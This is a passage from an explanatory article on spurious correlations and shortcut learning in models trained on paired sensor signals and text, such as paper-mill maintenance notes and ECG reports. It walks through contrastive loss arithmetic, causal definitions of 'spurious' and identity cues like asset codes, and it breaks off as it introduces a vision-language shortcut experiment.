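# Spurious correlations between text and sensor signals in multimodal models, and how to detect them without labels

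## How models learn from paired text and sensor recordings

Some machine-learning models learn from both sensor recordings, such as the vibration of a bearing or the electrical trace of a heart, and the text that people write about the same machine or patient. Such a model can describe a new recording in words, find old recordings that fit a description, or combine both sources into a forecast. Words and signals often go together for reasons unrelated to the fault or the disease, for instance because one analyst writes all the notes about one machine. Statisticians call these links spurious. A model that learns one will seem to work on ordinary tests until the analyst or the machine changes.

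Two paper mills in northern Sweden, SCA Munksund and Smurfit Kappa Piteå, run machines with thousands of sensors, according to *Condition Monitoring with AI at Your Elbow*, an account by SKF, a bearing manufacturer that took part in the research there. Software raises an alarm when a measurement crosses a limit. An analyst then looks at the signal and, if something is wrong, writes a note in Swedish about the fault and the repair it needs. Each analyst gets about 5,000 alarms a year, of which at most a fifth point to a faulty component, according to *Technical Language Supervision for Intelligent Fault Diagnosis in Process Industry* (Löwenmark, Taal and colleagues, 2021).

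The mills' database is organised as a tree. Each note belongs to an asset, which is one machine part, such as a roller, a drying cylinder or a gearbox. Each asset has sensors, each sensor yields differently filtered signals, and each signal has its own recordings. According to *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues, 2025), an asset on this kind of machine usually has two to four signals, each recorded four times a day for 6.4 seconds. A Fourier transform turns each recording into a spectrum of 3,200 values, which give the strength of the vibration at each frequency up to 500 Hz.

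*Labelling of Annotated Condition Monitoring Data Through Technical Language Processing*, a 2023 conference paper by Löwenmark, Taal and colleagues, reports that the mills had 2,385 notes from five years. The database still held signals for only the last six months, which left 319 notes. There were 38,597 recordings within ten days before or after those notes, or about 121 per note. For training, each recording is paired with its asset's note, so the same sentence appears in many pairs. The Swedish group calls training on such data technical language supervision, by analogy with natural language supervision, in which a model learns to recognise images from web captions.

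### Contrastive training

There are three main ways to train on pairs of this kind, and contrastive training is the one that the Swedish group borrowed from image models. It uses two neural networks, called encoders. One turns a recording into a vector $s$, the other turns a note into a vector $t$ of the same length, and the similarity of the two is the cosine of the angle between them. Training takes a batch of $N$ true pairs and raises the similarity of each recording to its own note relative to the other notes in the batch. The usual loss, InfoNCE, got its name in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). For recording $i$ it is

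$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(s_i,t_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\cos(s_i,t_k)/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$, the temperature, sets how sharply the loss reacts to small differences in similarity. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning of Medical Visual Representations from Paired Images and Text*, who used the loss on X-rays and their reports, describe it as the loss of an $N$-way classifier that tries to pick out the true pair. They add a mirror-image term in which each text has to find its own image, and take a weighted average of the two.

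The example below shows the arithmetic for a batch of three recordings, with invented similarities and $\tau = 0.1$. Recording A comes from a roller whose bearing has a damaged outer ring, B from a sensor with a broken cable, and C from a gearbox with a loose bearing.

| | Note A | Note B | Note C | Probability of own note | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
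| Recording B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Recording C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.27 | 1.33 |

Dividing recording A's scores by 0.1 gives 6, 2 and 5. Their exponentials are about 403, 7 and 148, so the probability of A's own note is 403/559, or 0.72, and its negative logarithm, the loss, is 0.33. The losses for the three recordings average 0.55. Matching notes to recordings instead, down the columns, gives losses of 0.32, 0.01 and 1.35, which average 0.56. Weighting the two directions equally gives a batch loss of about 0.56, compared with 1.10 (the logarithm of 3) for a model that assigns equal probability to all three options.

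Nearly all of the loss comes from pair C, whose recording lies closer to note A than to its own note. Training will adjust the encoders until recording C lies closer to its own note, and it can use any feature that separates recording C from recording A. That feature could be the rattle of a loose bearing or the ordinary hum of a gearbox, which has nothing to do with the fault.

The mathematics bears this out. Suppose that one note in the batch comes from the distribution of notes that go with recording $c$, written $p(x\mid c)$, and the rest come from the distribution of all notes, $p(x)$. The probability that note $x_i$ is the true one is then

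$$\frac{p(x_i\mid c)\prod_{l\neq i}p(x_l)}{\sum_j p(x_j\mid c)\prod_{l\neq j}p(x_l)}=\frac{p(x_i\mid c)/p(x_i)}{\sum_j p(x_j\mid c)/p(x_j)}$$

So the loss is lowest when the exponentiated similarity is proportional to $p(x\mid c)/p(x)$, the ratio of the note's frequency with this recording to its overall frequency. The logarithm of that ratio is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the note and the recording. PMI measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance, whatever the reason.

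Contrastive training became popular through images. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images from the web, in batches of 32,768. Treating every other caption in the batch as wrong does little harm when captions are that varied, but it does harm with the mill data, where descriptions often repeat. The 2021 mill study used an earlier version of the data, with 21,090 recordings and 109 notes that contained only 43 distinct descriptions, so any batch of more than 43 pairs must repeat one. If notes A and C in the table had the same wording, their vectors would be identical, neither could get more than half the probability, and the loss for recordings A and C would never fall below 0.69.

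In 2021, Löwenmark and colleagues therefore softened InfoNCE's targets, so that notes or spectra that resemble each other count as partial matches. They encoded the notes with a fixed, pretrained Swedish language model, used the spectra unchanged, and trained only two small networks, which reduced each encoded note and each spectrum to 64 numbers. Even so, they stopped after three passes through the data, because the loss on held-out pairs had soon begun to diverge from the loss on the training pairs. An analyst can type a fault description into the trained model, which returns the spectra whose vectors are closest to the description's.

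Repeated wording is also a problem in hospital data, at more than a hundred times the scale. In *CardioLoom*, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 2,781,289 heart traces and reports from 1,298,359 patients. They drew each pair with a probability proportional to $f^{-0.25}$, where $f$ is the number of times the report's exact wording occurs in the training data. A trace whose report wording occurs 10,000 times is thus a tenth as likely to be drawn as one whose report is unique. They also allowed a trace to have several correct reports in one batch. Compared with ordinary CLIP training, their method raised the average precision–recall score on heart diagnoses by only 0.013 when the model then learned from a tenth of the labelled patients, and by a statistically negligible 0.003 when it learned from all of them.

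### Generating text from a signal

A model can also learn to write the note. It receives the recording $x$ and the words so far, and assigns a probability to each possible next word. The loss adds up the surprise over the whole text:

$$L=-\sum_t \log P(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

Here $y_t$ is the word at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the words before it. The loss counts every word, whether or not it depends on the signal. After "drive", the word "side" is easy to predict without the recording. The recording matters for the words that determine the diagnosis, which may be a small part of the total.

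Before settling on CLIP, Radford and colleagues tried training a model to write image captions. It learned to recognise image classes three times more slowly than a simple baseline that predicted which words occur in the caption, regardless of order. Switching that baseline to contrastive training made it another four times as efficient. But users often want a written report, which a contrastive model cannot produce.

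This design is widely used. In industry, *FaultGPT* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns vibration into an image of frequency against time and generates a diagnostic report from it. Its training data came from a laboratory and two public datasets, not from the notes of a working plant. *AeroGPT* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) treats the vibration of aircraft-engine bearings as sound and adapts a large audio model to identify the fault. In medicine, *ECG-LENS* (2026) generates reports from heart traces. A separate contrastive model first produces a paragraph of likely diagnoses from the trace, in standard clinical phrases, and the text generator starts from that paragraph.

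*SensorLM* (Zhang, Ayush and colleagues, 2025), a Google model for data from smartwatches and fitness bands, combines the two losses by adding them with adjustable weights. Setting the generative weight to zero makes the training purely contrastive, and setting the contrastive weight to zero makes it purely generative.

### Fusing text and signal to predict something else

In both of those designs, the model learns to match the recording to the text or to generate the text from the recording. Other models take the text and signal together as input and predict a third quantity, such as the type of fault or next week's value of a time series. The loss is the error of that prediction.

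*A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that diagnoses bearing faults from vibration, statistics and spectral images computed from the vibration, and text describing the machine and its operating condition. The model reached 99.40% accuracy on a mixture of ten public datasets. Its accuracy was 20.26% on a machine that was not in the training data, and rose to 95.63% after it was given five labelled examples of each fault on that machine. The text contains no analyst's opinion of the fault. It can help the model interpret the vibration at a given speed and load, but it can also reveal which dataset the vibration comes from, and accuracy on the mixture does not distinguish between these two effects.

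Forecasters use the same design with news or expert reports as the text. *Does Multimodality Lead to Better Time Series Forecasting?* (2025) covered 14 tasks from seven fields and found that adding text helped on some datasets and with some models, while on others the best numbers-only method did at least as well. This is probably partly because, as *Does Text Actually Help?* (2026) argues, past values of a series already predict its future so well that little error remains for the text to remove.

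Some recent industrial systems rely less on joint training and more on looking up information. In MindRAG, which Löwenmark and colleagues built in 2025 for a kraftliner machine, a language model searches old notes and recordings for similar cases and uses them to answer the analyst's questions. *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system already in use that combines work orders, summaries of sensor behaviour and engineering knowledge of how parts fail. A rule-based check suppresses unsupported conclusions.

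### Why a maintenance note is not a caption

All these methods were developed on captioned images or plain text. Maintenance notes differ from captions in ways that affect what a model learns, most obviously in quantity. CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs, while the mill data in the first study had 21,090, built from 43 descriptions. Most recordings in such a database have no note, because analysts rarely write about healthy machines.

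The language is also unfamiliar to a model trained mostly on ordinary text. One note from the paper-machine data begins, in translation, "BPFO on DS bearing visible on FS". BPFO stands for ball-pass frequency, outer race. When the outer ring of a bearing is damaged, each ball that rolls over the damaged spot causes a small knock, and the knocks appear in the spectrum as peaks at a known frequency. DS and FS are the drive side and the free side of a roller. According to the rest of the note, the drive-side sensor is broken, which explains why the damage shows up on the free side. A general language model has few of these terms in its vocabulary and has to build them from fragments. Automatic clean-up can make this worse. A spell-checker may treat BPFI, the same fault on the inner ring, as a misspelling of the more common BPFO, and a program that reduces words to their stems may shorten both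 to BPF. Replacing a few key terms with plain descriptions helps the language model group similar notes, though it then also groups notes by the stock phrases they share.

A note has one date, but analysts may follow a bearing fault for several months. They also write some notes days after the repair, so recordings from a ten-day window around the note's date can come from the damaged bearing, the new one, or both.

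An image caption describes one picture, but a maintenance note covers many recordings, and this is the hardest difference to remove. The note describes an asset, based on trends across many recordings and on things no sensor measures, such as when the next planned stop is due. Löwenmark and colleagues explain in their 2025 paper how this produces false pairs even when nobody makes a mistake. Some bearing faults are visible in only one of an asset's signals, so the note does not fit the other signals it is paired with. A bad cable disturbs the signal intermittently, and the clean recordings in between are still paired with the note about the cable.

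Medical data are more like captioned data, because a cardiologist's report describes one particular trace. They are also plentiful. According to *Information-theoretic Multimodal Representation Learning for Electrocardiogram Signals* (2026), the public MIMIC-ECG collection holds 800,035 traces from 161,352 people, with accompanying reports. Data from wearable devices rarely come with text, because hardly anyone writes about an hour of their own heart rate. For SensorLM, Zhang and colleagues therefore generated the text for 59.7 million hours of data from more than 103,000 people, using templates to turn averages, trends and logged activities into sentences. *TimeCap* (2026) offers an open pipeline for making such captions but still describes paired text for wearables as scarce.

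### What "without labels" means

Researchers use inconsistent terms for this kind of training. Radford and colleagues noted that four groups had used much the same approach on images but had called it unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised respectively. Löwenmark and colleagues described the mill data more exactly as "unlabelled but annotated". The recordings come with notes and ordinary metadata (asset, sensor, date and shaft speed), but nobody has marked the true state of the bearing in each one. The group therefore had to score even its own fault classifier against groupings of the notes.

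The data also lacks a second kind of label, which would identify misleading features such as a phrase one analyst favours or the hum of one gearbox. A test for spurious links is label-free if it needs neither kind of label and uses only the pairs and the metadata.

That makes the metadata valuable, but they are easily lost. Luleå University of Technology released 21,090 of the mills' pairs as *Dataset with condition monitoring vibration data annotated with technical language*, but access is now restricted. According to its description, each note is paired only with recordings from the ten days before it, although the 2021 study, which has the same number of recordings, gives a window of ten days on either side. Each row holds an identifier, a spectrum, a note and the note's vector. The file has no column for the sensor or the machine part, so a test that compares recordings from the same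 asset can be run only in the mills' own database.

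## When a link between words and signal is real and when it is spurious

Contrastive training rewards any link between notes and recordings, whatever the reason. Statisticians call a correlation spurious if neither thing causes the other and the link comes from coincidence or from a third factor that affects both. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) illustrates this with the moon, whose phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. Tides and moonlight vary together, but changing the tides would not make the night brighter.

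Whether a link between a note and a recording is real or spurious depends on which third factor causes both. Damage to a bearing's outer ring causes knocks in the vibration and leads an analyst to write "BPFO" in a note. The model should learn this link, but the textbook rule would call it spurious because the knocks and the letters have a common cause.

### Real correspondence, spurious links and shortcuts

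The state of a machine, such as whether a bearing's outer ring is damaged, affects both the sensor recording and the analyst's note. A damaged bearing knocks, which shows up in the recording, and the analyst writes about the damage. The analyst usually learns of the damage from the signal, so the state often affects the note through the recording. Other factors can also affect the recording, the note or both, including the particular machine, the plant, the writer and the season.

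A real correspondence is a link between words and signal that exists because both depend on the state the words describe. Suppose someone damages a bearing's outer ring but leaves the machine, the plant, the analyst and the season unchanged. If knocks in the signal and the letters BPFO in the text both appear as a result, the link between them is real. A spurious link is a statistical link between words and signal that does not come from the state the words describe.

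The training loss cannot distinguish a real link from a spurious one, as an invented example shows. A plant has 200 pairs of notes and recordings, half from a gearbox and half from a roller, and on each machine the bearing is damaged in half of the pairs. A recording contains a knock exactly when the bearing is damaged, and a hum exactly when it comes from the gearbox. BPFO appears in 80% of the notes about damaged bearings and in 20% of the rest. The gearbox's analyst ends 80% of notes with "check at next stop", and the roller's analyst ends 20% that way. Each expression therefore occurs in half of all notes but in 80% of those paired with its sound, so BPFO has the same PMI with the knock as "check at next stop" has with the hum, log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47.

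| Link | PMI over all pairs | PMI among damaged bearings only | PMI within the gearbox only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "BPFO" and knocks | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |
| "Check at next stop" and hum | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

All damaged bearings knock, so among them the term "BPFO" in the text doesn't help predict the knocks. The link between the stock phrase and the hum remains in this group because it doesn't depend on the damage. Filling in the middle column requires labels for the bearing's state, while the last column requires only the machine's name.

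A spurious link is a property of the data, and it becomes a shortcut when a model learns it and uses it to lower its training loss. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, similarly distinguishes the attributes that correlate with a label in the training data from the smaller set that the trained model relies on. Its formula for the larger set is loose. Taken literally, it covers any attribute that changes the probability of a label, including real signs of a fault such as the knocks of a damaged bearing.

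Not every spurious link becomes a shortcut. For *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026), researchers planted five spurious correlations in training sets of sounds, and the classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, by Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, reports that which features a model uses depends both on how reliably they predict the label and on how easily the model can extract them. A gearbox hum is loud and present throughout a recording, while the knocks of early damage are faint, so a model could well rely on the hum even where the knocks predict the note better.

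Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give an exact condition for a model that is free of a given shortcut. Let $Z$ be something that should not matter, such as which machine the recording comes from, and let $X(z)$ be the input as it would have been had $Z$ taken the value $z$. The model $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

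for all values $z$ and $z'$. Nobody can record the same damage at the same moment on two different machines, so this condition defines the goal but does not provide a test.

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) gives a more measurable definition for models that act on images and instructions. The model takes a shortcut when it follows an irrelevant visual cue instead of the instruction. During training, task A always appears with cue A and task B with cue B. The researchers then swap the cues and count how often the model attempts the task that matches the cue rather than the one in the instruction. An equivalent test for maintenance data would use a recording that combines the roller's damage with the gearbox's hum.

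### How a note and a recording come to depend on each other

The model is supposed to learn the link between words and signal that comes from the machine's state, but there are usually other links. Each item in the side box of the diagram can be a common cause of both. Each machine has its own hum, and people write about "felt" on one machine and "gear teeth" on another. A technician has favourite phrases and regularly works on the same machines. A cold winter can thicken the oil, which changes the vibration, and also lead people to log more remarks about frozen pipes. Veitch and colleagues describe the same pattern in product reviews. If books attract more positive reviews and book buyers also click "helpful" more readily, positive reviews will look more helpful than they are.

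Two things that are unrelated across all machines can also become correlated because of what gets into the dataset. Veitch and colleagues call this selection. Their example is a collection of films with at least 100 reviews each. If most romantic comedies get that many reviews but only excellent horror films do, genre will predict quality within the collection. Maintenance notes are also a highly selective sample, because analysts write them only after alarms. Suppose analysts write up a slight rise in vibration only on machines whose failure would stop production. Phrases about lost production will then be correlated with weak signals, even though a machine's importance has no effect on how it vibrates.

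With repairs, cause can also run from the words to the signal. An analyst orders a new bearing, a fitter installs it, and the vibration changes because of the order. This can happen in the mill data because the pairs that Löwenmark and colleagues built can include recordings from after the repair. In a close parallel from medicine, *Shortcuts causing bias in radiology artificial intelligence* (2023) describes how models for chest X-rays can pick up on chest tubes instead of the disease. A chest tube is a treatment, so it shows that a doctor has already made the diagnosis.

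A link can also arise by chance, without any cause connecting the word and the signal. If a word occurs in only three notes and two machines are equally common, there is a one in four chance that all three notes are about the same machine, and a log contains many rare words. Bell and Wang describe a case in which the phase of the moon seemed to predict air pollution until a new sample removed the link. More data of the same kind will remove links due to chance, but not links with other causes. If the same analyst looks after the gearbox for another ten years, the log will just contain more cases of the stock phrase occurring with the hum.

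### Leakage, memorisation, hallucination and ordinary error

Data leakage occurs when a model trains on information that it will not have when it makes predictions. For example, a model meant to predict whether a bearing will fail this week might train on a work order from the day after the failure that says "bearing seized, replaced". The words describe the bearing accurately, so their link to the signal is real, but the model is useless for warning of failures. A model can also learn a shortcut without leakage, such as an analyst's habitual phrase, which is still available when the model makes predictions. The term leakage also covers splitting the data so that recordings of one machine appear in both the training and the test sets. Such a split does not create a shortcut, but it lets a model that recognises individual machines pass the test.

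A model memorises when it stores individual training pairs, for example by recognising the exact noise in one recording and returning the note that went with it. This fails on any new recording, so an ordinary held-out test exposes it. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as rules that pass this test and fail only when conditions change. They trained a network to tell stars from moons on images where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left. The network learned the positions, so it did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved.

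Memorising and learning a shortcut are less distinct than this suggests. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a fixed pattern to a few training images of one class, in datasets of 50,000 or 60,000 images. One to three such images could be enough to teach the network a general rule, so that it assigned that class a markedly higher probability whenever the pattern appeared in a new image. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed, so a standard test would have missed the shortcut.

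Hallucination describes a model's output, whatever produced it. If a model reports outer-ring damage and nothing in the recording supports that, it has hallucinated. It may have relied on a shortcut, such as the hum of a gearbox whose old notes often mentioned such damage. It may also not have used the recording at all, just as image-captioning networks, according to Geirhos and colleagues, can produce a plausible caption without using the image. But a model that relies on a shortcut can still produce only true reports for years, as long as the gearbox keeps damaging its bearings.

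An ordinary error is a wrong answer based on the right kind of evidence, as when a model that relies on knocks misses some because a nearby pump drowns them out. A single typo by an analyst, such as BPFI for BPFO, only adds noise to the data. But if an analyst regularly mistakes electrical interference for bearing damage, the interference and the word "damage" will reliably occur together even though the damage does not exist, which creates a spurious link.

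### Four hard cases

The same word can have a real link to one part of a signal and a spurious link to another. Suppose that one technician calls outer-ring damage "crickets", after the sound, and no one else uses the word. The word names a real fault, even though it looks like a personal quirk that a careful engineer would delete. Its link to the knocks from the damaged bearing is real, because damaging a bearing would make both the knocks and the word appear. If the technician works only on drying cylinders, the word also has a spurious link to the background noise of those machines.

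*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) offers two measures of how a word relates to a label. A word's probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label would change if another word replaced it. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to a text with another label would produce the label in question. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so a model can safely ignore it. The word "not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, since its effect depends on the words around it. The same is true of "crickets", which may be the only word in a note that names the fault, yet "crickets gone after greasing" describes a healthy bearing. When Joshi and colleagues removed necessary words of this kind from a model's internal representation, its performance fell significantly.

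A plant's name can correctly predict a higher fault rate. Suppose that 30% of alarms at one plant and 10% at another come from real damage, and that a certain vibration pattern is four times as likely with damage as without. By Bayes' rule, the pattern means a 63% chance of damage at the first plant and 31% at the second, so ignoring the plant's name would make the estimates worse. Yet the link between the name and the pattern is spurious as evidence about this bearing, because damaging the bearing changes its vibration but not the plant's name. The test used in the table above would miss this, because the link runs from the plant to the damage to the vibration and so vanishes among bearings in the same state, just as a real correspondence does. A link that remains when the state is fixed is at least partly spurious, but one that vanishes may still be spurious.

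Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals. It could identify the hospital almost perfectly, partly from a metal token on the scan, and combining this with each hospital's pneumonia rate was enough for reasonably good predictions. It did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. In the plant example, if better lubrication cut the first plant's fault rate to 10%, a model that relied on the plant's name would still give a 63% chance of a fault when the correct figure was 31%.

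"Sensor replaced" is a harder case, because the words are true and the replacement did change the signal. A clean signal after a noisy one is good evidence that someone has fitted a new sensor, so the link is real if the words describe the sensor. But an analyst who searches for "sensor replaced" may want to see what a failing sensor looks like. The link is spurious for that purpose, because a model that has learned it will return recordings from new, healthy sensors.

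The last case is a true link that holds at only one plant. Suppose a fan stands on a steel floor that resonates at 40 Hz when the fan's bearing wears, and the local technicians write "floor humming" when they notice the resonance. The link is real because bearing wear causes the resonance that the technicians describe, but it does not exist at a plant with a concrete floor.

### Rival criteria

Researchers disagree about such cases partly because they mean different things by "spurious". *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers to see why researchers called correlations spurious. Only 12 papers (4%) used a causal definition. More often, papers called a correlation spurious because it would not hold on new data (126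 papers, 44%), was irrelevant to the task (104 papers, 36%), was harmful (28%), or was one a human would not use (18%). Some papers gave several reasons.

Stability has a formal version in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023). Let $Y$ be the thing to predict, such as a fault, and $E$ the environment, such as a plant. A feature $X_S$ is stable if

$$Y \perp E \mid X_S$$

which means that for anyone who knows the feature, the name of the plant adds nothing to what they know about the fault. A feature is unstable if the name still adds something. Usefulness is a looser criterion, which asks only whether the feature improves the predictions that someone needs. The table applies all three criteria to the hard cases, taking the task to be ranking alarms at the plants that supplied the training data.

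| Link | Runs through the state the words describe | Holds at other plants | Useful for ranking alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Crickets" and knocks | Yes | No, others do not use the word | Yes |
| Plant name and knocks | No | No, fault rates differ | Yes, until the rates change |
| "Sensor replaced" and a clean signal | Yes for the new sensor, no for the old fault | Probably | No |
| "Floor humming" and 40 Hz resonance | Yes | No | Yes |

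The humming floor separates the criteria most clearly because the link is causal but not stable. Discarding it would reduce accuracy at the one plant where it works. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* illustrates this with coloured pictures of handwritten digits. The shape of the digit gives the right label 75% of the time in every environment, while the link between colour and label changes from one environment to the next. A model that uses only shape is reliable, but less accurate than one that also adjusts its use of colour to each environment.

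The largest practical comparison is evidence against the causal criterion, at least in its usual form. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt trained models for 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, using only the features that clearly cause the outcome. Models that used every available feature were more accurate in all 16 tasks, on both familiar and new populations. Adding effects of the outcome, such as high blood pressure when predicting diabetes, also helped on new populations. In simulations, causal features did better only when the new population differed strongly from the old one.

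This result undermines the hope that sorting features by cause will automatically produce a model that transfers, but it doesn't contradict the definition of real correspondence. That definition requires only that the link run through the state, whether the signal is a cause or an effect of that state. Nastl and Hardt kept the causes of the outcome, which for a bearing fault would be load, age and poor lubrication. A rule that kept only causes would discard the vibration sensor, because vibration is an effect of the fault.

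Other definitions are purely statistical, and they contradict each other. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) defines a spurious attribute as one that does not predict the class. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) examines a proposal by Gardner and colleagues that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, since context can always reverse a word's meaning. Eisenstein uses a toy grammar to show that correlation and causal influence can each occur without the other. If reviewers happen to like pizza, the word "pizza" predicts a good review but does not cause the review to be good. If negated and plain sentences are equally common in good and bad reviews, "wasn't" predicts nothing by itself, yet deleting it reverses the verdict.

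The same can happen in a maintenance log. If half of the notes that mention BPFO say it is rising and half say it has gone, and half of all recordings contain knocks, the term "BPFO" alone may have a PMI of zero with the knocks. The full phrases still correspond to the state of the bearing. A low PMI for a single word therefore doesn't prove that the word is meaningless.

Stability, like usefulness, depends on a choice, in this case the range of environments. Bell and Wang point out that no correlation holds in every conceivable dataset, and that researchers rarely say which datasets they have in mind. Ploddi, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, separate two ranges for medical models. A model built on patients in Manchester hospitals may have to work in all British hospitals, or for a different population, such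 as people who visit a family doctor. Similarly, the humming-floor correlation holds for ten years at one plant but not across two plants.

Whether a link is spurious therefore depends on the model's stated use. Veitch and colleagues call this a "problem-specific judgement", and Eisenstein argues that no meaningful definition is possible without knowledge of the domain. A usable statement of that use specifies what condition the text should describe, where the model will work and what information it will have when it runs. An example is "name the bearing fault in a new recording from any drying cylinder in either mill, using nothing written afterwards". Here the mill's name is a spurious cue, and "sensor replaced" should be left out of the input because it was written after the recording. The mill's name would be legitimate evidence if the model were instead used to decide which mill's alarms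 to check first.

Once the use is fixed, whether a given link serves it is a matter of fact about bearings, floors and technicians, though that fact cannot be determined from unlabeled pairs alone.

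## Identity cues that text and signal share

A work order often begins with an asset code, such as R14 for the fourteenth roller on a machine. The roller's recordings also show where they come from, because its frame and floor resonate at particular frequencies whatever the bearing's condition. The code and the resonance are both identity cues, features that show which asset, sensor, site, person or period a note or recording comes from. When a paired note and recording both contain cues to the same asset, a contrastive model can match them without learning anything about faults.

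### Matching pairs with no knowledge of faults

Contrastive training rewards any feature that helps match notes with recordings, whatever the feature means. A feature helps if it has a counterpart in the notes and differs between the pairs in the batch. A feature that occurs only in recordings, such as random amplifier noise, cannot help because nothing in the notes varies with it.

A hypothetical plant with 32 rollers, each with its own resonance, illustrates how much an identity cue can lower a model's loss. Every note starts with the roller's code and then gives one of four diagnoses: outer-ring damage, inner-ring damage, a loose bearing or a broken cable. A batch contains 32 pairs, eight for each diagnosis. A model that recognises only the diagnosis can narrow the choice for each signal to eight notes, so its loss cannot fall below log 8, or 2.08. The table gives the lowest possible loss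 for three kinds of batch.

| Pairs in the batch | Model uses neither cue | Diagnosis only | Roller only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One from each of 32 rollers | 3.47 | 2.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Two from each of 16 rollers, with different diagnoses | 3.47 | 2.08 | 0.69 | 0 |
| All 32 from one roller | 3.47 | 2.08 | 3.47 | 2.08 |

A random batch from a large plant resembles the first row, so a model can solve the task by matching codes to resonances. Early in training, learning to recognise faults also lowers the loss, so the model may learn some of both cues. Once it can recognise the rollers, learning about faults lowers the loss no further. The model has to rely on the diagnosis alone only when the whole batch comes from a single roller.

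### What the theory guarantees

Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, proved what this kind of training recovers under ideal conditions. They assume that hidden factors produce the two halves of a pair, here a recording $x_1$ and a note $x_2$:

$$x_1=f_1(c,s,m_1),\qquad x_2=f_2(c,\tilde{s},m_2)$$

The factors $c$, which they call content, are identical on both sides. The factors $s$, called style, also affect both sides, but chance sometimes alters them on one side, which gives $\tilde{s}$. The remaining factors, $m_1$ and $m_2$, each affect one side only. In place of InfoNCE itself, the proof uses the form that the loss approaches as the number of wrong pairings grows without limit:

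$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_1(x_1)-g_2(x_2)\rVert-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(H(g_1(x_1))+H(g_2(x_2))\big)$$

Here $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the encoders and $H$ is entropy. The first term pulls the vectors of true pairs together, and the second spreads the vectors out so that the encoders cannot give every input the same one. By the theorem, encoders that minimise this loss produce $g_1(x_1)=h_1(c)$ and $g_2(x_2)=h_2(c)$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are invertible functions. The vectors therefore contain all the content and nothing else, although the content factors may be mixed together.

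The assumptions are strong. The functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ must be smooth and invertible, so that each half of a pair preserves every factor that went into it. All factors must vary continuously, with no gaps in their range. The two halves of every pair must have the same content, each style factor must have some chance of changing between them, and the encoders must output exactly as many numbers as there are content factors.

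"Content" in this theorem means whatever the two sides reliably share. If every note has the right asset code and every recording has the roller's resonance, the roller's identity is content. Bearing damage may not be, since analysts miss it, misname it or write about it weeks late. In *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to captions that omit a factor, such as the size of a cat, or get it wrong, such as calling a black cat red. Under similar assumptions, the best vectors depend only on the factors that the text neither omits nor alters. For a maintenance log, this suggests that an ideal model could encode the asset's identity but not the damage.

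The same result suggests that the model should stop encoding the roller's identity if engineers delete the asset codes from the training notes or replace them at random, because the text then no longer reliably identifies the roller. This works only if no other words identify the roller, and a mention of a felt or a gear tooth may do so. Cai and colleagues also note that their simplified loss need not have the same minimum as the practical one.

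Daunhawer and colleagues tested their theorem on simulated data and on rendered scenes with short descriptions. In the simulations, the vectors predicted content almost perfectly but did not predict factors specific to one modality. They also predicted style well when it depended on content, with $R^2$ values up to 0.89. In the scenes, the image and text always agreed on an object's shape and position, and the model kept both unless its output was very small. With a larger output, it also kept the object's colour, which the text described only approximately.

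The text encoder also kept information about phrasing, which the theorem rules out. Each description used one of five types of phrasing, unrelated to the image, and a classifier could recover the type from the text vector with 48–80% accuracy. The researchers attribute this to phrasing being discrete, whereas the theorem assumes continuous factors. Asset codes and fault types are also discrete, so the theorem can guide work on maintenance data but isn't guaranteed to hold there. The researchers conclude that contrastive training without a limit on output size can encode any shared factor.

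### The experiment with matching numbers

If a model kept everything that text and signal share, an identity cue would do little harm, because the model would learn the roller and the damage together. In 2024, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues showed in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* how far training can fall short of this in practice. They adapted a 2021 image experiment by Chen, Luo and Li to Flickr30k and MS-COCO, two collections in which each photograph has five captions.

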